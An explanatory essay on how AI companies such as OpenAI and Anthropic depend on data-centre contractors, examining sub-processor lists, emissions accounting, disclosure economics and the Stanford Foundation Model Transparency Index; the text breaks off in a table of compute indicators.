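# Transparency measures in AI companies: what naming data-centre contractors reveals, and whether disclosure reduces hidden harms

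## How AI companies depend on contractors, and how disclosure is meant to work

AI companies run their models in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that can draw as much electricity as a city. Few of these companies own everything they use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rent much of their computing power from other firms, which in turn rent buildings, hire builders and buy electricity. Even Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which own many data centres, rely on contractors. The harms that can result, such as polluted air near a gas turbine or poor working conditions at a supplier, are tied to particular sites and contracts, and the people who live or work there often cannot find out which AI company the site or contractor serves.

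The remedy reformers most often propose is disclosure, meaning information that a company publishes about itself, by choice or because a law or contract requires it. Disclosure is meant to reduce hidden harms, which are damage to people or the environment that those affected, or the public, cannot see or cannot trace to the company responsible. For example, a resident may hear a turbine without knowing which company's AI model it powers.

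### The firms behind one answer

At least five kinds of firm help produce a chatbot's answer. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, trained the model. A compute provider, often a cloud company rather than the developer, supplies the computers that run it. The building may belong to a landlord that owns none of the chips inside. A site developer found the land and arranged its connection to the grid before the landlord became involved. A utility or the operator of on-site generators supplies the power.

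One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does when it runs its own models on its own chips in its own buildings. In other cases, different companies fill them. Chris Crosby, who heads the data-centre company Compass, said on a podcast from the energy news site Heatmap that Compass buys land, brings in power and puts up the building, and the tenant then brings its own servers. Work on the land starts before Compass has a tenant. His interviewer, the former federal energy regulator Allison Clements, pointed out that the developer a town negotiates with may therefore not be the company that has to maintain the relationship afterwards.

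Several companies are involved in the first campus of OpenAI's Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas. Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, and Crusoe constructs the buildings, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. In July 2026, it put the computing equipment's power at 824 megawatts. Crusoe also installed equipment to generate electricity on site, separately from the public grid. It had finished 360 megawatts of this on-site power by January 2026, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects.

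Even a data centre's address does not establish which company will use it. In March 2026, Crusoe said it would build two more buildings and another power plant on the same tract in Abilene, this time for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI notes that the expansion was first meant for OpenAI and Oracle, and that Nvidia and Meta reportedly took an interest before Microsoft got it. A 2025 record that listed OpenAI as the expansion's user would have been wrong a few months later.

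The chain of firms is even longer at River Bend, a campus in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana. Hut 8 (2025), the listed company developing the site, announced a 15-year, $7.0 billion lease for 245 megawatts of computing capacity. The tenant is Fluidstack, which operates clusters of AI chips, and the end user is Anthropic. Google, which competes with Anthropic in selling models, guarantees the lease payments. Jacobs designs and constructs the buildings with equipment from Vertiv, according to a note on the financing by the law firm King & Spalding. The utility Entergy Louisiana supplies the electricity.

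Sources differ in which of these firms they name. In Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana*, both the state agency and Entergy identify Fluidstack as the tenant. Hut 8 described its partnership with Anthropic in a separate statement. Press accounts also disagree about which company holds the right of first offer on a further 1,000 megawatts at the site. 10/12 Industry Report's *Hut 8 lands a massive partnership for its West Feliciana data center* names Anthropic, while Asianet Newsable names Fluidstack.

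AI companies can also rely on outside investors to own the data centres they use. In August 2026, Macquarie announced Theseus Infrastructure, a venture that will develop data centres and lease them to Anthropic as anchor tenant (Macquarie, 2026). Funds managed by Macquarie will own the venture together with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

The division of work between firms also affects which sites a company's promises cover. In February 2026 Anthropic pledged to cover electricity price increases that its data centres cause for other customers. Business Today (2026) reported that the pledge applies directly where Anthropic builds a data centre, alone or with partners, and that Anthropic said it was exploring further options where it leases capacity from cloud companies. A household near a leased site would need to know the terms of the lease to tell whether the pledge protects it.

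### Five routes by which facts come out

Voluntary publication is the simplest route to disclosure. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in data centres with Fluidstack, and named two states, Texas and New York. A company that publishes voluntarily decides how much detail to give and can stop publishing.

Customer contracts also lead companies to disclose information. A business that passes its clients' data to an AI company wants to know who else will handle it, so OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of sub-processors, the outside companies they use to handle customers' data. Customers also receive environmental figures. In June 2025, AWS's *Customer Carbon Footprint Tool now includes location-based emissions* (2025) announced that users of Amazon's cloud could see their emissions calculated by two methods instead of one. Those figures cover only the customer's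 own use of the cloud, so they are little help to someone who lives near a data centre and wants to know its total emissions.

Filings to investors often reveal more, frequently those of the smaller partner. Securities law requires a listed company to tell shareholders about contracts large enough to matter to them. A $7 billion lease clearly meets that test for Hut 8, but a guarantee of the same lease matters much less to Google's finances. The Better Data Center Project, a group that studies the industry's energy use, mapped Anthropic's contracts using stock-exchange filings, statements by partners such as Amazon and SpaceX, and press reports, according to KIberblick's *Anthropics KI-Strom kommt 2028 fast nur aus Gas* (2026). Of about 15 gigawatts under contract, the group could tie only between 5.9 and 9.6 to specific sites in the United States, according to its *How AI is powered* (2026).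 Filings can also be incomplete because companies frequently redact the contracts they must file with the US securities regulator, as the Stanford accounting scholar Kevin Smith points out in his lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

A company that wants to run gas turbines generally needs an air permit, and the application becomes a public document. According to Cleanview, Crusoe applied to the Texas environmental regulator in January 2025 for its generators at Abilene. Permit applications are usually more specific than corporate reports because the regulator needs to know which machines will run and where. But they are filed under the applicant's name, so a search for applications by OpenAI would have missed Crusoe's. Trackers such as Epoch AI therefore combine regulatory filings with satellite images and company statements.

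Some reports reach only a regulator. This is an old pattern. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes how American government agencies in general gathered vast amounts of information about risks for experts to use, most of which stayed scattered in official files. Citizens often had a right in principle to see it. The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 widened that right but left exceptions, including one for trade secrets. A confidential report can still reduce harm if the regulator acts on it, but outsiders have no way to check whether the regulator did.

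### Two ways to count emissions

A disclosed fact can still mislead. Electricity is the standard example, because companies report its emissions in two ways. Location-based emissions are those from the power plants that supply a site's grid, before any credit for renewable energy bought elsewhere. Market-based emissions are what remains after the company subtracts renewable energy it has bought through contracts or certificates. Both methods come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for corporate carbon accounting, and Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* provides for both.

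Suppose a data centre uses 1 million megawatt-hours in a year, an average draw of about 114 megawatts. The US average is 369 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, or 0.369 tonnes per megawatt-hour, in the figures that Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, use. The location-based total is then

1,000,000 × 0.369 = 369,000 tonnes.

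Now let the company contract for 800,000 megawatt-hours of wind power in another state. If the remainder counts at the same rate, the market-based total is

(1,000,000 − 800,000) × 0.369 = 73,800 tonnes.

Enough wind contracts would reduce the market-based total to zero, but the location-based total would not change, and the local grid would still have to meet the full load. The example may also understate emissions by assuming an average grid. Guidi and colleagues studied 403 large American data centres and found that their electricity was 52% more carbon-intensive than the national average. At that intensity, the location-based total in the example would be about 561,000 tonnes.

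The market-based method has some merit because a contract can pay for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. That lowers emissions somewhere, but the location-based figure gives the buyer no credit for it. Contracts may not have that effect often enough, however. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) notes that such purchases let companies meet net-zero goals, but that it is unclear whether they reliably cut emissions. A proposed rewrite of the rules has divided both technology companies and scholars, according to Heatmap's *The Obscure Philosophical Battle That Could Reshape the Clean Energy Economy*.

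The layers also complicate the emissions accounts. A cloud company counts emissions from the electricity it buys in its total for purchased power. The developer that rents the computers would count the same emissions under its supply chain, if it publishes such a count. Neither the location-based nor the market-based figure includes gas that a company burns in its own turbines, because the rulebook classes it as a direct emission. A carbon total by either method also leaves out the nitrogen oxides and soot that the neighbours breathe.

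### From a published fact to changed conduct

Publishing the right figure reduces harm only if several things follow in order. Someone must be able to use the figure and must act on it. The company must lose something as a result, such as sales, a permit or its reputation, and must then change the harmful practice and not only its reporting. This chain condenses the "action cycle" that Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil developed in papers and in their book *Full Disclosure*, a study of eighteen disclosure policies. They found that the information such policies produce is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it should serve.

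Fung and colleagues use restaurant grades in Los Angeles County as an example of the cycle working. Since 1997 restaurants there have had to display an inspector's grade of A, B or C in the window. Research they cite found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that kitchens got cleaner, and that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. The conditions were unusually favourable, because diners see the grade when choosing where to eat and can usually walk to another restaurant, and owners notice the empty tables.

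Disclosure can fail if any of those conditions is missing. US law requires employers to label hazardous substances, but the labels have had little impact, partly because workers have few other job options and little power to change their current jobs. House buyers could use data on toxic releases, but they don't receive it at the estate agent's office. The last condition, that disclosers respond as the law intended, is the easiest to overlook. When the United States made manufacturers report toxic releases, total reported releases fell, but some firms may have switched to more toxic chemicals that weren't listed, and others changed only their methods of estimating. Hospitals that must report some aspects of patient safety may let the unreported ones slip, or discourage high-risk patients from coming (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013, *Targeting Transparency*). Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish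 policies that have effects, meaning they change somebody's behaviour, from policies that are effective, meaning they change it in the direction the law intended.

A company can also act before the public reacts to a disclosure. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures were published. A lack of public reaction is therefore weak evidence that a disclosure rule has failed, since managers may have acted on the reaction they expected.

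Data centres look much more like factories than restaurants. The people who breathe a turbine's exhaust mostly don't choose a chatbot on that basis, and cancelling a subscription would barely affect the company. These residents can act through permit hearings, lawsuits and votes. But Clements observed on the Heatmap podcast that the location, power supply and tax terms have often been decided before the first local meeting. The company whose demand caused the project also doesn't necessarily bear the loss when it is blocked. If a county refuses a site developer's permit, the developer bears the cost and the AI company can look for capacity elsewhere.

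This is close to the objection that the scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised against transparency as an ideal. They argued that seeing a system may not lead to understanding it, and that understanding it may not give anyone control over it, although people tend to assume both. Exposure shames only those who are vulnerable to shame, and a company can hide an important document among thousands of trivial ones. The ideal also leaves individuals to find and interpret the facts, when they may have neither the time nor the standing to act on them. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) makes a similar but narrower argument, that algorithms can't be held to account without a critical audience.

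Ananny and Crawford accepted that looking inside a system can yield insight and prompt further investigation, but they objected to stopping there and wanted scrutiny of how its human and technical parts connect. Fung, Graham and Weil would agree that publication alone does little, though the two groups differ on the remedy. The action cycle suggests better-designed disclosure, such as a grade in a restaurant window, whereas Ananny and Crawford's argument leads back to who has the power to impose a consequence. For an AI data centre, that problem of power seems to me one that better formatting cannot fix, because a clearer emissions table gives a resident no new right to refuse the turbine.

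### Why silence does not always give a firm away

According to an economic argument called unravelling, disclosure should hardly need to be compulsory. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who produces a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime. A sensible buyer asks what the charts he did not show would have revealed.

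Smith illustrates the logic with students whose grade averages spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal theirs, an employer will assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs too. The best student in any silent group is always above the group's average, so this continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain. Applied to companies, the argument implies that if a firm will not publish its water use, the public can infer that its water use is terrible.

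The conclusion depends on strong assumptions: disclosure is truthful, it costs the firm nothing, and the audience knows that the firm has the information. Ronald Dye dropped the last assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If some firms have never measured the harm, and cannot prove that they have not, the audience cannot tell whether a silent firm lacks data or is withholding bad results. Firms with bad results can therefore stay silent without revealing that they have them.

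The size of the shelter can be worked out. Let quality run evenly from 0, the worst, to 1, the best, and take 1,000 firms of which half have measured theirs. Firms that have measured a quality above some threshold t speak, and those below it stay silent. The silent group then holds 500 firms that never measured, with an average quality of 0.5, and 500t firms that are hiding a bad result, with an average of t/2. The audience cannot tell them apart, so it credits every silent firm with the average of the whole group:

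(500 × 0.5 + 500t × t/2) ÷ (500 + 500t) = (1 + t²) ÷ (2 + 2t).

A firm exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between speaking, which earns it t, and silence, which earns it this average. Setting the two equal gives

t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

Of the 500 firms that measured, the worst 41% (about 207) stay silent. Their true average is 0.21, but the audience rates them at 0.41. As a result, the 500 firms that never measured are underrated, because the audience also rates them at 0.41 when their true average is 0.5.

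The threshold t falls as fewer firms have the excuse of not having measured. It is about 0.24 if only a tenth of firms have not measured, and if every firm has measured it falls to zero and unravelling returns. In the model, a law that made every firm measure, and made it known that they had, would therefore lead firms to disclose nearly all their results, even with no duty to publish them.

In practice, the cost of disclosure keeps some firms silent. If disclosing costs a firm an amount c, for instance because competitors learn something from it, the threshold in the even-spread example becomes 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps the worst 20% silent even when everyone knows they have the figures. Smith thinks cost is the more likely explanation for silence wherever managers clearly have the information. A data-centre operator receives a metered electricity bill, so it can hardly claim not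 to know how much a site uses, and commercial secrecy is the more natural defence. But an AI company may truly not know about working conditions at a subcontractor's subcontractor, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that knows and stays silent.

Audiences are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which some players had private information and could reveal or withhold it. They revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many of the other players did not treat silence as a bad enough sign unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Those players knew who was withholding information, whereas a resident of Abilene who has never heard of Lancium or Crusoe cannot infer anything from what either company leaves out.

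## The supplier lists that OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The lists of sub-processors that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are the closest thing either company has to a standing register of suppliers. A resident of Abilene who wanted to know whose computers run OpenAI's models could start with OpenAI's list, and reporters use both lists to confirm cloud contracts. But the lists are meant for business customers, and which suppliers appear depends on that purpose.

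### The duty behind the lists

The duty to name sub-processors comes from European data-protection law. Suppose a law firm in Paris uses OpenAI's models to summarise letters from its clients. The firm is the "controller", because it decides what happens to the personal data in the letters. OpenAI is the "processor", because it handles the data on the firm's behalf. If OpenAI runs the model on Oracle's computers, Oracle is a sub-processor. Under Article 28 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a processor may not bring in another processor without the controller's written authorisation. The controller can give general authorisation for future suppliers, but the processor must then tell it about any planned addition or replacement so that it can object.

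The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, reads the duty broadly. Its *Opinion 22/2024* (2024) states that controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, however low the risk. The law does not require a public page, because an email to each customer would satisfy Article 28. But Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in November 2025, and it is easier to inform that many through a web page.

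Both companies repeat the duty in their standard contracts. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), customers authorise the listed suppliers in advance, and OpenAI promises notice of changes by blog post, in-service message or email to those who subscribe. A customer then has 30 days to object. If the two sides cannot resolve the objection, either may end the contract for the affected service, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees.

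Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) promises notice before a new supplier gets access to personal data. Customers have only 15 days to object, after which Anthropic treats silence as consent. Objections must be based on reasonable concerns about data privacy or security, so a customer could not use the clause to object to a supplier's use of gas turbines. OpenAI's clause doesn't limit the grounds, but a customer who objected to the turbines would have to be willing to stop using OpenAI's services.

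### Who is on each list

OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026), last updated on 9 July, has four columns: the supplier's name, the OpenAI products it serves, the places where it processes data and the purpose. It includes nineteen outside companies, six of them listed for "cloud infrastructure". In OpenAI's *Sub-processor List* (2025), effective from 30 April, Microsoft was the only company listed for that purpose.

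| Cloud supplier | Places of processing, April 2025 | Places of processing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 16 countries | 23 countries |
| CoreWeave | Not on the list | Norway, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| Oracle | Not on the list | Brazil, Japan, Malaysia, Netherlands, United Kingdom, United States |
| Google Cloud | Not on the list | Finland, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom, United States |
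| Amazon Web Services | Not on the list | United States |
| Cerebras | Not on the list | Canada, United States |

All six serve the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models, and the business and education versions of ChatGPT. A seventh company, Cloudflare, delivers web traffic and hosts web pages from whichever of its data centres is closest to the user. Most of the remaining suppliers handle customers' data without running the models. Snowflake stores it, for example, while TaskUs and Accenture provide customer support and review content that OpenAI's systems have flagged.

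The sub-processor list describes Cerebras, which makes AI chips, as a cloud company with processing in two countries. This indicates that Cerebras handles customers' data on computers it operates, as well as selling chips for others to install. By contrast, *OpenAI's $122B push for AI infrastructure*, a summary of OpenAI's supplier strategy, groups Cerebras with the chip makers Nvidia and AMD.

Anthropic's list had 20 suppliers in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms and policies. Three provide cloud infrastructure: Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. The same three were on the list when ConductAtlas captured it in mid-October. Anthropic gives the location of each as "Worldwide" and the products as "All Products". Cloudflare routes traffic, and Palantir supplies the cloud for the version of Claude sold to the US government.

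Anthropic's list has become less specific about location. An earlier version, Anthropic's *Subprocessor List*, placed both Google Cloud and Amazon in the United States, but the list now says "Worldwide". The change probably reflects a real expansion, since Anthropic explains on a support page that it may route traffic to selected countries in the US, Europe, Asia and Australia, while storing data in the US. However, "Worldwide" does not identify those countries, whereas OpenAI names the countries on its list. ConductAtlas' *Core Cloud Infrastructure Subprocessors* adds that Anthropic does not specify how it divides data among the three clouds. OpenAI gives no such division either. Some of Anthropic's business customers can choose where their traffic goes, but outsiders cannot learn the locations from this.

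### How Google Cloud reached OpenAI's list

Google Cloud's addition to OpenAI's list in 2025 is the best-documented test of how much an entry reveals and how late it appears. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive provider of data-centre infrastructure until January 2025. A source told Reuters, in a report the Cyprus Mail carried, that OpenAI and Google had discussed a contract for months but the arrangement with Microsoft had stopped them from signing one.

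On 30 April, OpenAI's list named only Microsoft as a cloud supplier. OpenAI and Google finalised their cloud deal in May, and Reuters reported it in June, citing a source. OpenAI added Google Cloud to its list in July. Reuters' *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025) reported the addition in a version dated 17 July.

The entry therefore appeared about two months after the deal and a month after the press had reported it. It let anyone confirm the deal on OpenAI's own website in July, whereas readers in June had to trust an unnamed source. It also established that Google would handle customers' data, which the deal alone did not show, because OpenAI could have rented Google's computers just for training. The entry contained nothing about the contract's size or price, or the buildings involved.

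None of this shows that OpenAI broke its duty to customers. The duty concerns who handles their data, and signing a contract with a cloud company does not by itself give that company customer data. If Google's computers processed no customer data before July, OpenAI had nothing to tell customers in May. Oracle's absence from the April list may have the same explanation. OpenAI had already launched Stargate with Oracle and SoftBank, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the Abilene campus only began to come online during 2025.

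This timing suits customers, who need to know before their data moves, but it is of little use to people who live near a data centre. A supplier can process data only in a finished building, which already has its local permits and power connection. A resident who relied on the sub-processor list to learn which company was coming would find out after the hearings had ended.

### What the lists leave out

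A sub-processor list can leave out suppliers that a developer uses only for training. Developers train models for their own purposes, so these suppliers don't count as sub-processors unless the training involves data that the developer handles for customers. Anthropic stated this limit in the earlier version of its list, which covered personal data for which it "acts as a data processor", such as data it receives through a business customer. Developers seldom provide the missing information elsewhere. In May 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts freely downloadable models, checked the documentation of its 4,000 most-downloaded models and found that their makers only sparsely disclosed the hardware used for training.

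The scope also varies by product. In *Scope Limited to Customer Data Under the DPA*, ConductAtlas interprets OpenAI's list as covering the API and business services, but not ChatGPT for individual users. OpenAI includes a note for individuals who pay for ChatGPT, but it concerns only a feature that builds web pages. OpenAI has a separate list for its advertising products, the *Ad Tools Sub-Processor List* (2026), which again includes Microsoft and Google Cloud. Anthropic's list is broader because it includes the companies that check the identity of individual Claude users.

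Even so, Anthropic's list in July did not include CoreWeave, Fluidstack or SpaceX, all of which are among its computing suppliers. *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* (Ji, 2026) reports that Anthropic had signed an agreement with CoreWeave by early May 2026. Anthropic is also building data centres with Fluidstack and renting capacity from SpaceX that it expected to improve service for individual subscribers, as DataCenterNews reported. OpenAI's list does include CoreWeave.

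The missing names have possible innocent explanations. Anthropic may use CoreWeave's machines only for training, and Fluidstack's sites may not have begun to serve customers. Anthropic may also operate rented machines itself, so that their owner never has access to the data. An outsider cannot tell which of these is true. A missing name therefore proves very little, just as a company's silence in Dye's model may mean only that it has not measured a harm.

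Fluidstack is a large omission from both OpenAI's list and Anthropic's. In figures that appeared in Local 10's *Anthropic announces $50B investment in new US data centers* (2025), it ranked third among companies securing data-centre capacity, behind Oracle and Google and ahead of Meta, Amazon, CoreWeave and Microsoft.

The lists omit building owners because companies like Crusoe and Lancium can do their work at Abilene without touching a customer's files. The same is true of SoftBank and any utility. The location column gives only the country because data-protection law treats transfers abroad differently from transfers within a territory. For that purpose, "United States" is enough whether Oracle's computers are in Abilene or Chicago.

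The lists also omit capacity and price. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE, and Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts, according to DataCenterNews. Both suppliers get the same kind of entry as a company that rents out a single room of servers. The number of gigawatts would be of little use to a customer deciding whether to trust Amazon with its files, but someone estimating the demand for gas in a particular county would need it.

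Following the chain from one list to the next does not help much to locate data centres. Cloudflare's list for its customers (2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and CoreWeave as sub-processors, but for the location of OpenAI's servers it refers the reader to OpenAI's cloud providers. OpenAI's list includes Cloudflare, so a reader can end up back at Cloudflare's list without having identified a building. AWS is somewhat more informative. It publishes a log of changes that names the subsidiaries running its infrastructure, and one entry records the addition of Amazon Data Services Costa Rica. Researchers can at least search for a subsidiary's name in land and company registers.

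### How six developers name their infrastructure

Developers also name suppliers and sites in announcements and on web pages about their data centres. How much they reveal there depends a good deal on whether they own the buildings.

Companies that rent data centres tend to name the partner but are vague about the location. Anthropic named two states but no towns in its announcement with Fluidstack. When Macquarie, GIC and Anthropic announced their Theseus venture, they gave no sites, capacity, timetable or sum of money, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*. OpenAI has been more open about its showcase site in Abilene, which will hold 450,000 Nvidia chips when complete.

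Companies that build their own data centres are usually more specific about where they are. Microsoft brands its large AI sites Fairwater and says they are in Atlanta and near Milwaukee. It also identified the Atlanta site's users as itself, OpenAI and other AI developers (Fortune, 2025). Google and Meta each maintain web pages on the campuses they own, organised by town. xAI, now part of SpaceX, publicises its Colossus data centres by name, and the second is expected to reach 2 gigawatts with 550,000 chips, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

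The source of a site's electricity is the hardest detail to find. Microsoft, Google and Meta announce individual power contracts, such as Microsoft's agreement to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island, but the electricity bought this way goes into the grid, so the contracts do not show which plants supply a given campus. Willison (2026) recounts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that the gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site initially ran without air permits because the company classed them as temporary.

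The table brings together what each developer names, and notes where the fact came from somebody else.

| Developer | Cloud supplier | Building owner | Site | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six companies on its list | Not on its list | Countries on its list; Abilene in announcements | Not on its list; Crusoe's permit application covers generators at Abilene |
| Anthropic | Three companies on its list; others in announcements | Macquarie funds and GIC for Theseus; Hut 8 announced the River Bend lease | "Worldwide" on its list; Texas and New York for Fluidstack | Not on its list; Louisiana's announcement involved Entergy |
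| Microsoft | Largely itself | Itself, at Fairwater | Atlanta; near Milwaukee | Individual power contracts |
| Google | Largely itself | Itself, at its own campuses | Towns, for its own campuses | Individual power contracts |
| Meta | Largely itself | Itself, at its own campuses | Towns, for its own campuses | Individual power contracts |
| xAI | Itself | Itself | Colossus, in Memphis | Gas turbines, at first without air permits |

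None of the six appears to publish a complete list of the data-centre companies it contracts with. Anthropic's nearest thing to an infrastructure policy is the page with its pledge on electricity prices. There it also promises to cut its power use during peak demand and to use water-efficient cooling, but it does not list its sites. In June 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease American data centres, according to the Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. A company has fair reasons to keep such agreements quiet, since some will fall through and a known buyer pays more for land, but those reasons weaken once construction starts.

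OpenAI's contracts are similarly scattered. Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* compiles deals with five cloud companies, data-centre projects with SoftBank, Oracle and the United Arab Emirates, and reported commitments of more than $1 trillion over ten years.

Outsiders fill the gaps with estimates. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the number of chips it uses from its annual power figures. The method assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, and divides the added power by what each type of chip draws once installed. This gives a reasonable estimate of how many chips OpenAI uses, but doesn't show where they are. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it has no definitive breakdown of who owns the world's AI computing power, and assigns a significant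 minority to "Other". Stanford researchers lead the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 each year, partly on whether they name their compute providers.

### What the lists are good for

For customers, the lists work much as the law intends. In June 2026 Microsoft added OpenAI to its own list of sub-processors for parts of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. Some requests could now go to computers that OpenAI operates, whereas Copilot had by default run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's machines. *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) notes that administrators can switch the new service off or restrict it to certain staff without losing the models that Microsoft hosts. In terms of the action cycle, customers can use the information and act on it at once, and the supplier loses business when they do.

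People who never signed a contract also see changes to the lists. After Anthropic announced three additions on 26 March 2026, tencentshill, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, wrote in *Anthropic Subprocessor Changes* that Microsoft Azure was the notable one. Other readers guessed that Microsoft wanted to host the Claude models in Copilot itself, and several worried about outages. One thought that publishing such a list without being asked was a good sign. Another asked what a sub-processor was and suggested "data loophole" as a more honest name.

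Archives let people catch changes that a company does not announce, but someone has to read the versions to see what changed. ConductAtlas recorded a change to Anthropic's list between 9 and 21 July 2026, but both versions contain the same 20 suppliers, and only the surrounding text differs.

The lists can be criticised for looking more complete than they are. A reader who finds 19 companies on OpenAI's website, each with its products, locations and purpose, could easily conclude that these are all the companies behind ChatGPT. This is a mild form of the mistake Ananny and Crawford warned about, in which people think they understand a system because they can see part of it. OpenAI weakens this criticism by stating at the top of its page that the list concerns customer data as its contract defines it. The list becomes misleading when someone offers it as evidence that a company is open about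 its infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic could prevent that misreading by adding one sentence saying that the lists exclude training suppliers, landlords and power companies.

Large customers could in principle use the lists for more than the law requires. Many have climate targets, and OpenAI's contract lets them object to a new cloud supplier on any ground and leave if the two sides cannot agree. This gives them more leverage than a household near a turbine has. But to object to a particular power plant, a customer would need to know which data centre handles its requests, and OpenAI discloses at most the country.

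## The Stanford index: comparing 13 developers

Sub-processor lists differ so much in scope that they are a poor basis for comparing AI companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index instead scores every developer on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, with one point for each yes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which scores 13 developers on the flagship model each had in May 2025.

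Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, human labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 cover its use after release. Each indicator has written criteria and an example of an answer that would earn the point.

### How a company gets its score

In April 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators. Seven did so: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models [CRFM], 2025). The researchers used public documents to write the reports for six others: Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek of China, Mistral of France, and the image generator Midjourney. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched the same kinds of sources. It found relevant information that the human team had missed on an average of 13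 indicators per company, but people still had to remove material that only looked relevant.

The remaining companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part, so the index has no scores for them. One company told the researchers that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

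Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could contest them, correct its answers or disclose more. Companies updated an average of 18.9 answers at this stage, and the average score rose by 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gaining 19 points.

### The results

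The final average was 40.69, down from 58 in the 2024 edition.

| Developer | Score out of 100 | Points for computing power, out of 9 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 9 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | 1 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 1 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | Researchers |
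| Meta | 31 | 2 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 1 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | Researchers |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, five of the most influential developers, all scored between 31 and 46. These five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one. They also consider whether the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures, but know of no evidence that it does.

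That explanation is plausible but hard to test on 13 companies. DeepSeek, which does not belong to the Forum, scored 32. Meta's total is close to OpenAI's, but the two got the same result on only 66 of the 100 indicators, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI matched on 85.

Differences in customers explain more of the spread in scores. The four companies that sell their models mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68, and the seven that serve both businesses and consumers average 30. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer made it. Like the diners in Los Angeles, these customers can use the answer to choose a different supplier. But selling to businesses does not guarantee a high score, as Amazon's 39 shows. One company refused to take part, saying that this type of transparency was not appropriate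 for enterprise-focused companies.

### The nine indicators on computing power

The nine indicators on the computing power behind a model are the most relevant to the harms that worry a data centre's neighbours. The table shows which companies earned each point. AI21 Labs' point for chips and Meta's for carbon are inferred from the subtotals and the paper's text.

| What the company must disclose | Companies that earned the point |
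|---|---|
| Amount of computation in the final training run | IBM, Writer |
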